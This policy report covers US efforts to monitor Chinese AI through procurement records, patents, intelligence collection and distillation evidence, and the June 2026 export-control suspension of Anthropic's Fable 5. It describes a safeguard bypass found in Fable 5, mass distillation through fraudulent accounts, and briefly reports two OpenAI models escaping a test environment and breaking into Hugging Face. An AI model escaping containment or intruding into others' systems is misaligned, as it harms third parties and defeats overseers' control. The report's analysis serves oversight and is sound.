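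China's tighter control of military purchasing information, which NZ Herald reported in 2025, makes trends harder to read. If notices about AI become rarer, the military may be buying less or publishing less. Old records help distinguish the two. If a unit that used to publish dozens of AI notices a year suddenly publishes none, it has more likely changed its publishing rules than stopped buying. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on more than 850,000 military purchasing records since 2020, and CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the Chinese AI watchboard, compiled 2,857 AI-related contract awards.

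### What patents, papers and job advertisements add

Patents reveal more about methods than purchasing notices do. In October 2024 China's National University of Defense Technology applied to patent a way of processing satellite images with language models. The application named two versions of Meta's Llama model and included OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether the university had used any OpenAI tool. A patent application shows that the inventors thought an idea was worth protecting, but they may never have built it.

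Some patents also name the chips that researchers used, a detail that satellite images can't show. According to The Decoder, Reuters found 35 filings that mentioned Nvidia's A100, a chip under American export restrictions. The institutions may have bought the chips before the restrictions began, so the filings don't prove smuggling.

Academic papers can reveal doubts that would never appear in a tender. In June 2024 a group that included Chinese military researchers described adapting Llama to analyse public information for commanders. They also warned that current language models invent too many facts to be used directly in this work. An analyst estimating how fast the military will adopt AI needs to know about such doubts, because an army may buy software it distrusts but rarely use it.

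Governments learn less from counting papers than from reading them. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) lists the Chinese institutions whose researchers had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, between 2021 and 2024. Tsinghua University had 643 papers accepted, Huawei had 228, and an academy of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, had nine. The academy's researchers may do little advanced work, or they may publish little of it.

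Job advertisements can hint at plans before there is a product or a paper. If a Chinese developer advertised for engineers who could move large training runs onto Huawei chips, analysts might infer that it expected to lose access to Nvidia's. But companies also advertise for projects they later cancel.

Public records rarely describe internal models. Chinese regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025, but Recorded Future notes that the rules mainly burden developers who want to sell to the public. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers may leave no regulatory record of it.

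A rival can also plant false records. Chinese military researchers worry that foreign competitors will use AI to produce fake technical documents, and Haver warns that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts. A fake patent is easy to write, but analysts can check a suspicious one against evidence that is harder to fake, such as a matching purchase or a research team with a long publication record.

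### What spies could add

IFP proposed in August 2026 that the NSA, CIA and FBI collect more intelligence on China's AI industry. The proposed targets were regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, the laboratories' computer systems, the companies that service those systems, and chip makers. The US government has not said whether it accepts the proposal or how much of this the agencies already do.

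The people and systems on IFP's list hold different information. Executives know when they plan to release a model, and leading researchers know which methods worked. A laboratory's computers may hold test results for models that few employees have used. Regulators receive companies' filings, and chip makers know how many working processors they produce. A company that maintains a laboratory's computers may know little about AI but give a government easier access to them.

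IFP wants the three agencies to run this work from one joint organisation, so that they can combine human sources, intercepted communications and counterintelligence, which means detecting and disrupting foreign spies. If a source said that a Chinese developer's internal model could complete week-long research projects, intercepted messages might show whether the company's engineers give it such projects. Counterintelligence officers could look for signs that China had discovered the source and was feeding the source false information. They might also learn what Chinese developers lack by seeing what Chinese spies try to steal. If each agency kept its evidence in a separate computer system, analysts might never combine it.

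IFP wants analysts to have access to raw reporting, which would also help them spot evasion of chip export controls and broken promises about managing AI risks. But one disloyal analyst with access to all of it could expose many sources at once. Agencies limit access partly for that reason, so they would have to decide whether faster warning was worth the risk.

Laboratories can make spying harder. IFP advises American AI companies to monitor their software, watch their buildings, give each employee only the information the job requires, and mislead suspected spies. Chinese laboratories can use the same methods. Restricting information is particularly effective, because a source who works on one part of a model may not know how well the whole model performs. Limits on researchers' foreign travel would also remove chances to approach them at conferences abroad, where doing so is safer than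 in Beijing.

Secret reports can also be wrong when no one is trying to deceive the government. A researcher may exaggerate a project to impress a friend, and a stolen test report may describe a model that the developer has since replaced. A government still needs to compare secret reports with tests of released models and estimates of the rival's chips.

### What American AI companies see

American AI companies hold evidence that satellites and patent searches could not provide, because Chinese developers use their models. The companies can see requests and account activity, and can sometimes link accounts that work together. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the 8 September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software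 development. Part of MiniMax's internal engineering therefore passed through Anthropic's systems.

Companies also notice misuse by foreign governments. In June 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted several operations, probably from China, that used its models for propaganda and surveillance. One had tried to generate social media comments about the closure of the US Agency for International Development. Such cases show how some operators use AI, but little about how good China's own models are.

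Most of the public evidence from companies concerns distillation. Just Security reported that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. Mahmood told the House China committee in April 2026 that OpenAI had sent it a memo that February accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for distillation.

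Anthropic published numbers in February and June 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), brought them together.

| Company that Anthropic accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

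Anthropic counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in all. SCSP warns that these are one company's allegations, covering different periods, and not independently verified counts.

The figures for Alibaba show why such campaigns are hard to spot. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 1,150 per account. That is roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send, so a provider that examined one account at a time might see nothing odd.

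Chinese developers often reach American models through "transfer stations", intermediaries that disguise where a request comes from. The three agencies therefore advise providers to look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs including uninterrupted use day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. An ordinary business running automated software overnight could show the first sign, so providers need to see several signs together.

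Providers can learn more by watching a suspicious account than by closing it. Within a day of one Claude release, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model, which suggests it was following Anthropic's work closely. Closing every suspicious account would slow the copying, but Anthropic could no longer see what the developers wanted. The agencies suggest, as a compromise, that providers give suspects weaker or subtly altered answers without telling them. But legitimate customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

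### How strong is the government's case?

The September advisory names the American models that each Chinese company copied and, in some cases, the Chinese models it trained with the results. For example, the agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

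An American provider can see what a customer asks but usually not what the customer does with the answers. The agencies may have linked the answers to particular Chinese models through secret collection, or inferred the link from the requests and from similarities between the models. American officials became more definite over the summer. On 22 July the director of the White House science office had said only that Moonshot "may have operated a covert platform", according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

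Some details in the advisory are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, about seven months after R1 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or their dates may be imprecise. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and use. These details don't undermine the whole case, but some models on the lists may not be evidence of theft.

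China rejects the accusation. After the White House made a similar claim in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The embassy added that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", as TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported. The embassy did not address Anthropic's account figures in either statement.

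The American companies have a commercial interest in these claims. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fear that imitation models could undercut their prices and take their customers. A bill that the House considered in April would prompt officials to weigh sanctions on companies that copy American models, and such sanctions would hurt the accused developers. However, Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) described the industry's largest companies as divided.

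That interest is a reason to check the figures independently, but it doesn't make them false. Anthropic also embarrassed itself by revealing that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its defences. An outside auditor could examine a sample of the accounts and judge how confidently Anthropic had linked them to each Chinese company.

### Does distillation explain China's small lag?

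Distillation can save a developer much of the trial and error behind a frontier model. Developers typically teach a model general knowledge from trillions of tokens of text, then use a much smaller set of examples to improve its reasoning, coding and other skills. A rival that collects billions of tokens of worked answers from Claude or GPT gets a large supply of those examples without producing them itself. It still has to build the underlying model and train it well.

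Distillation affects estimates of cost and compute. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. A distilled model also benefits from some of the compute that an American company used for the original. Analysts who looked only at DeepSeek's own chips could underestimate what it could build, or conclude that compute mattered less than it does.

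Distillation also makes a small lag a poor guide to what Chinese developers could do alone. On CAISI's scale, the best American score rose by nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a six-month lag is about 360 points. Suppose Chinese developers keep pace by distilling American models but would improve by only 40 points a month without doing so. If American companies blocked all distillation, the gap would grow to 600 points in a year, a ten-month lag. If Chinese developers could instead improve by 55 points a month alone, the gap would grow to only 420 points, a seven-month lag.

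Nobody outside China knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the number of exchanges with Claude isn't enough to determine it. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to MiniMax, but DeepSeek didn't necessarily gain proportionately less, because a few thousand well-chosen examples may be more useful than millions of routine ones.

Experts disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft through distillation "part of the reason" for that progress. SCSP recognises that Chinese engineers have made real gains, but says that benchmark scores alone can't separate those gains from the effects of copying.

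The timing of China's progress is also weak evidence for the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. SCSP compares the United States and China on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. China trailed by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies date the copying campaigns from "at least late 2024", so they have documented copying only for the last part of that period. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points, even though the alleged copying continued. Copying may have started earlier than the agencies know, and American progress may have accelerated.

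Analysts could get better evidence by watching what happens when American companies block distillation. If Chinese models then improved more slowly in the skills their developers had been copying, but not in others, analysts would have good reason to think that distillation had driven much of the models' earlier progress. They would need to see this across several releases to be confident, because a single disappointing model could have other causes.

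A rival that copied enough coding ability to automate some of its own research might also become less dependent on copying, so blocking the rival later might have less effect. CNAS (2026) noted that MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped to train itself.

Officials responsible for cyber defence should use the measured lag, because a distilled model that can break into a hospital's network is as dangerous as one that Chinese engineers built alone. Officials estimating how long an American lead might last, however, need to know how much of China's progress depends on the outputs of American models.

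### What the November 2026 House report added

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models on 20 November 2026. In their investigation, they questioned three American companies that use Chinese models, consulted AI developers and security executives, and received classified briefings. They concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labelling companies, which prepare examples for AI developers.

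The committees' report gives the advisory only limited independent support on distillation, because the committees drew on the advisory and consulted American AI developers. The committees may have seen separate evidence in the classified briefings, and they put some material in a classified annex that outsiders can't check.

The committees also described how American businesses use Chinese models. Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in OpenRouter's American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American businesses that test and adapt Chinese models learn their strengths and weaknesses, so they could be another source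 of information for the government.

Uren called the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warned that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but he pointed out that any AI system could have hidden problems. DoorDash, the third company in the investigation, already treats the models' outputs as untrusted and puts several layers of protection around them.

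The committees also argued that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind, particularly in hacking. They cited a September report by an American developer that a new open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the report is right, IFP's forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos by the end of 2026 came true early for at least one important skill. However, the comparison came from a competitor. By the committees' account, Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous to release five months earlier, so a Chinese model that matched it would still be about five months behind.

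### Getting companies' evidence to government analysts

American companies can help the government monitor foreign AI only if the right analysts receive their evidence. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information with each other to detect distillation. This helps because a developer that loses access to Claude may switch to GPT or Gemini. The House China committee also wanted the government to support an information-sharing centre for the industry.

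Intelligence analysts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before approaching people in American industry, according to an opinion article on DeepSeek in The Cipher Brief. The agencies treat such contact as foreign intelligence collection, which requires close review. The article argued that these rules made more sense when companies had less to offer, and called for regular, mostly unclassified conversations instead.

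The review is still useful because a provider's account records contain information about Americans as well as Chinese developers, and a company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse an informal request. But an analyst doesn't need account records to ask an engineer how a published training method works. The agencies could make such technical conversations easier while keeping strict review for requests about customers.

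## How does access to developers in a crisis differ from access in peacetime?

In peacetime, an American AI company decides how much the government sees of its unreleased models. In a crisis, officials can stop the company from serving its customers, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. The company then has a strong reason to show them more.

None of these powers reaches a developer inside a rival state. The Commerce Department could keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models, but it can't make Moonshot AI hand over a model or answer a question. The European Union has some legal power over foreign companies that offer models in its market, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for discussing AI incidents, but neither lets American officials into Chinese laboratories.

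### What American developers can teach analysts about Chinese ones

Officials want access to American developers partly to judge foreign ones. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of CAISI's new testing agreements.

CAISI needs a good measure of American models' capabilities to tell how far Chinese models lag behind them. If the American companies cooperate, it can test their models without the outer safeguards, which might otherwise make the models refuse some hacking tasks and cause CAISI to underestimate the American lead.

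Analysts can also learn which signs come before a leap in AI capabilities if American companies tell them what was happening internally when the companies' hiring, publishing or chip use visibly changed.

Officials can also test an American model to learn early what a rival will be able to do once it catches up. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before such technology spread. Officials who tested Mythos that spring could see which kinds of software a Chinese equivalent would later threaten.

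Access to American developers is a poorer guide to when the rival will catch up. Analysts who used the American timetable to predict the Soviet bomb were wrong by years. A Chinese developer with fewer chips and a supply of distilled data may also reach the same capability by a different route, with different signs of progress.

### Access in ordinary times

CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

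President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside organisations get the model, which may be well before its public release.

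A White House official confirmed in August that the scheme was complete, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments. The answer matters to Britain because UK AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch.

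The order has two gaps that matter for monitoring foreign AI. The 30-day review is timed by counting back from a planned release, so there is no set date for reviewing a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. The definition of a covered model also depends on hacking ability, so a model that was outstanding at automating AI research but ordinary at hacking might not be covered.

Companies can also withhold much about the models they submit. A tester can measure what a model does without learning how many chips the company used, how it trained the model or how much of the research was done by AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participants may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. But they can decline to answer, and a company can stay out of the scheme.

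Evaluators who work inside an AI company for months could watch how its researchers use an internal model, which a test before release can't show. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Because these evaluators are not government officials, intelligence analysts would benefit only if the evaluators or the company passed on what they learned.

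The same is true of the auditors promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company should hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, like the agreements and the June order.

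### Powers for an emergency

Of the laws available in an emergency, the Defense Production Act is the best suited to learning about AI models. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. President Biden relied on it in his October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the order required developers of the most powerful models to start giving the government their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but another president could restore the requirement with a new order while the act remains in force.

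The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. The act fits AI models less well, because Congress exempted "informational materials" and a model's answers arguably qualify. It also works by stopping transactions, so it is of little use to an official who wants to examine a model.

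The government chose export controls in June 2026. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to a model.

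### How the government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the finding.

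At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for the company. It had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it cut off everyone's access.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later tested other models on the one working attack in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight models it named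 could produce the same demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic was defending its own product, so these results need independent checking, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. One of the eight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, was Chinese. If Anthropic's test was sound, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not deny China this skill. A government that routinely tests Chinese models could have checked whether they had it before sending its own letter.

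The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The harder question was whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign engineers fairly well, since they may handle the model's parameters. An ordinary customer gets answers from the model but never receives the model itself. The Commerce Department had itself written in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

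Commerce could reply that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay's answer is that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover ordinary finished software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June.

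Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a 26 June letter in which Commerce let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and its own foreign staff. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

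In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane, notes that Commerce set no criteria for doing so and offered no appeal.

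Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a large allocation of compute for government testing and research. It said it would share its reports on misuse with the government before publishing them, which could help analysts who study how foreign groups use American models.

Officials gained access after the order of 12 June because Anthropic wanted its product back; the order itself did not let them inspect anything. An export control is a clumsy way to get information, because it harms the company, its customers and American allies, and officials learn only what the company offers in the negotiation.

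### What happened to the word "voluntary"

In his order of 2 June, Trump said he was not creating a mandatory licence for new AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners. This requirement did not legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own review scheme and Commerce acted under a different law. Companies had less reason to care about that distinction, since they now knew that officials could close a product within hours.

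OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers at the government's request, and said that such reviews were not sustainable. Lawyers at HSF Kramer described the scheme as "not-so voluntary", because a company that stays out risks a sudden export control. Conner's title calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later vowed to use export controls and other powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

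A threat like this probably brings more companies into the scheme, but it may make them less candid. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to test the safeguards, and it still lost the product three days after launch. Another company might conclude that cooperation offers little protection. It might also search less hard for flaws, or avoid writing them down, if a report could lead to a shutdown. Sacks says the government acted only after Anthropic refused a request, which would teach companies a different lesson. Outsiders can't tell which lesson companies drew, because they don't know what companies have told officials since June.

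| | Peacetime access | Crisis access |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned release or a joint research project | A specific alarm, such as Amazon's report |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements and the order of 2 June 2026 | Export-control law in June 2026. The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers are alternatives |
| Speed | Up to 30 days of testing before the first outside release | About 90 minutes to comply, then 18 days of negotiation |
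| Scope | Models that companies choose to submit, mainly their hacking ability | Whatever officials name. In June, two models and every foreign user |
| Who sees the data | CAISI, the NSA and specialists from other agencies | No fixed list. In June, Commerce and CAISI were involved, and Amazon helped review the evidence |
| Protection of trade secrets | The order calls for confidentiality, limits on use and protection against insiders | General law on business secrets, with no published terms for AI models |
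| Duration | Continues from one model to the next | Until officials lift the order, which they can later reimpose |

### The case for preparing in peacetime

Access to developers in a crisis would work better if the government already had the people and records it needed. A handful of companies hold most of the expertise, so an official who starts looking for experts on the day of an emergency will probably have to call the company under suspicion or one of its competitors. In June the government relied on a finding from Amazon, which is both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic.

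*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal in response to the June episode. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency, with CAISI as its technical core, that could investigate an urgent claim within 72 hours. The agency could then order a temporary remedy and would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

Rasser argues that three days would be enough for the agency to check one claim against results it already held from routine testing. A full examination of a frontier model takes much longer, and developers themselves test for months. In June, for example, reviewers could have tried Amazon's method on Fable 5 and set the same task for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If the weaker models had succeeded too, officials would have known by Monday that the flaw gave attackers little they didn't already have.

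He also proposes remedies between doing nothing and a shutdown. A narrow flaw might require a repair and closer monitoring. If a flaw were more useful to attackers, the agency might restrict who could use the model. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

An incident in July shows why records matter as well as staff. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it before learning where it came from. If a similar attack hit a power company during a dispute with China, officials might suspect Beijing. They could rule out American systems much faster if every developer could search its own records for the attack that night.

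Companies and the government would have to agree on data formats beforehand to make such a search possible. Each company might record, in the same layout, the time, the model version and the outside addresses its software agents contacted. Officials could then send every company the same query, and a company with no match would not have to hand over any customer data. Without a common format, engineers would spend the first days of an emergency working out how to compare five sets of records.

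Staff take longer to arrange. Security clearances can take months, so a specialist hired after an attack may not be able to read the intelligence about it. CAISI had roughly 30 staff in July 2026, and Rasser suggests lending it people from the NSA and the national laboratories. Officials and companies also need to know whom to contact on the other side, including engineers who can answer at night. A letter sent on a Friday evening with 90 minutes to comply left no time to find the right person.

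A reserve of outside experts could fill the remaining gap. Academics and former company researchers could get clearances in peacetime, take part in a few exercises a year and keep their regular jobs until officials called them. The private specialists that IFP wants intelligence agencies to hire could also join. The reserve would need conflict-of-interest rules, since many of the best-informed people own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one.

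### What could go wrong

Companies would bear much of the cost. If a review delayed every release by 30 days, an American developer would lose a month of sales each time, but its researchers could keep working on the next model, so it wouldn't lose a month of its technical lead. Rasser argues that most of the review could run alongside companies' existing testing. Smaller developers would find it harder than Anthropic does to spare engineers and compute for government testers.

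Mission creep is a more serious concern, because the agencies that test models also want to use them. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. If it gets a month of exclusive access to a model that finds unknown software flaws, it has a reason to keep some of those flaws secret for its own operations. The June order calls for limits on how officials use a model during the review, but the scheme that contains those limits is unpublished. A system for searching companies' records after an attack could also turn into routine surveillance of their customers unless the law restricted it to emergencies.

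Leaks could help the rivals that the government is trying to monitor. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers. A foreign spy who broke into one agency might get what would otherwise take several thefts. Testers can reduce the risk by leaving models on the developer's servers, but then the developer may see the testers' questions, including classified ones. For the most sensitive tests, the government has to keep its own copy of the model and accept the risk of a leak.

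Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer, because many people already suspect it. In February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic sued. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that one court permanently blocked a key designation while an appeals court upheld another. When Commerce acted in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills.

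None of this proves that the order was retaliation, and officials can hold a grudge while also having a real security concern. Rasser would make the government prove its case. Officials would need an independently confirmed finding to keep a restriction in place, courts could review it, and the order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The agency's leaders would serve fixed terms so that a minister could not replace them at will. Congress would also have to stop officials from bypassing the agency by using a law that lets them act faster, as Commerce did ten days after Trump signed the voluntary scheme.

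## How has the United States organised the work?

The United States divides the monitoring of foreign AI among different agencies. The Commerce Department tests Chinese models and controls chip exports, several intelligence agencies collect secrets, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has to combine what they find.

| Body | Its part in monitoring foreign AI | Public figures on its size |
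|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tests released models | About 30 staff in July 2026. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 |
| CIA | Recruits human sources and writes analysis from all kinds of evidence | Secret |
| NSA | Intercepts communications and runs classified tests of AI models' hacking ability | Secret |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services' intelligence branches | Study how foreign armed forces use AI | Secret |
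| ODNI | Sets priorities for the 18 intelligence agencies and combines their judgements | $568 million for its management account in the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027, plus a secret amount |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Licenses exports of chips and investigates smuggling | About $191 million in fiscal year 2024 |

The figure for ODNI comes from the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It is less than 1% of the $81.9 billion the government requested for national intelligence that year.

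In 2021 the CIA set up one centre for China and another for technology and transnational threats. Chinese AI laboratories are of interest to both. The NSA opened its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023, chiefly to protect American AI from foreign spies and hackers.

Most questions about Chinese AI need several of these bodies. Suppose the president asks whether Huawei could double its chip output next year. The Bureau of Industry and Security has licence records for the American equipment that Chinese factories have bought. The CIA might have a source at a supplier, and the NSA might have intercepted an order for memory chips. Someone then has to combine this evidence into one estimate and explain how confident the agencies are in it.

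President Trump moved some of the technical work towards the NSA in June 2026. His order on frontier models told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the new testing scheme. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, even though its CAISI had experience with such tests. The order does not limit the classified tests to American models, so the NSA could test a Chinese open-weight model to learn whether it crosses the American threshold for a "covered frontier model". The public would probably not see the result.

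### The instructions since 2024

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made collecting intelligence on foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority. It also made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the main point of contact for developers who wanted the government to test their models. The intelligence priority was narrower than monitoring foreign AI, because an agency could meet it by catching Chinese spies in California without learning how capable China's own models were.

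The institute turned towards foreign models in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. He told it to evaluate the capabilities of American and adversary AI, study how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and look for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in them. CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek and Kimi models under this mandate. Lutnick issued the mandate in a statement, so a later secretary could replace it with another.

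The AI Action Plan followed a month later. Its recommendation on foreign frontier projects named the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office, but put none of them in charge. The plan also called for CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which CAISI later did with Kimi K2 Thinking.

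Congress gave the Pentagon a more explicit duty in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a steering committee to assess how adversaries' use of AI could develop over various periods, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence. The committee must also examine the technologies that might make it possible, such as AI agents and chips modelled on the brain, and the infrastructure they would need. This is close to a net assessment, which compares two sides' strengths and weaknesses. But the committee consists of senior officials who have other jobs, and it is due to expire at the end of 2027.

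Trump signed his own memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about how American agencies use AI, but it also calls for the United States to keep its technical advantage over adversaries. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that it directs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

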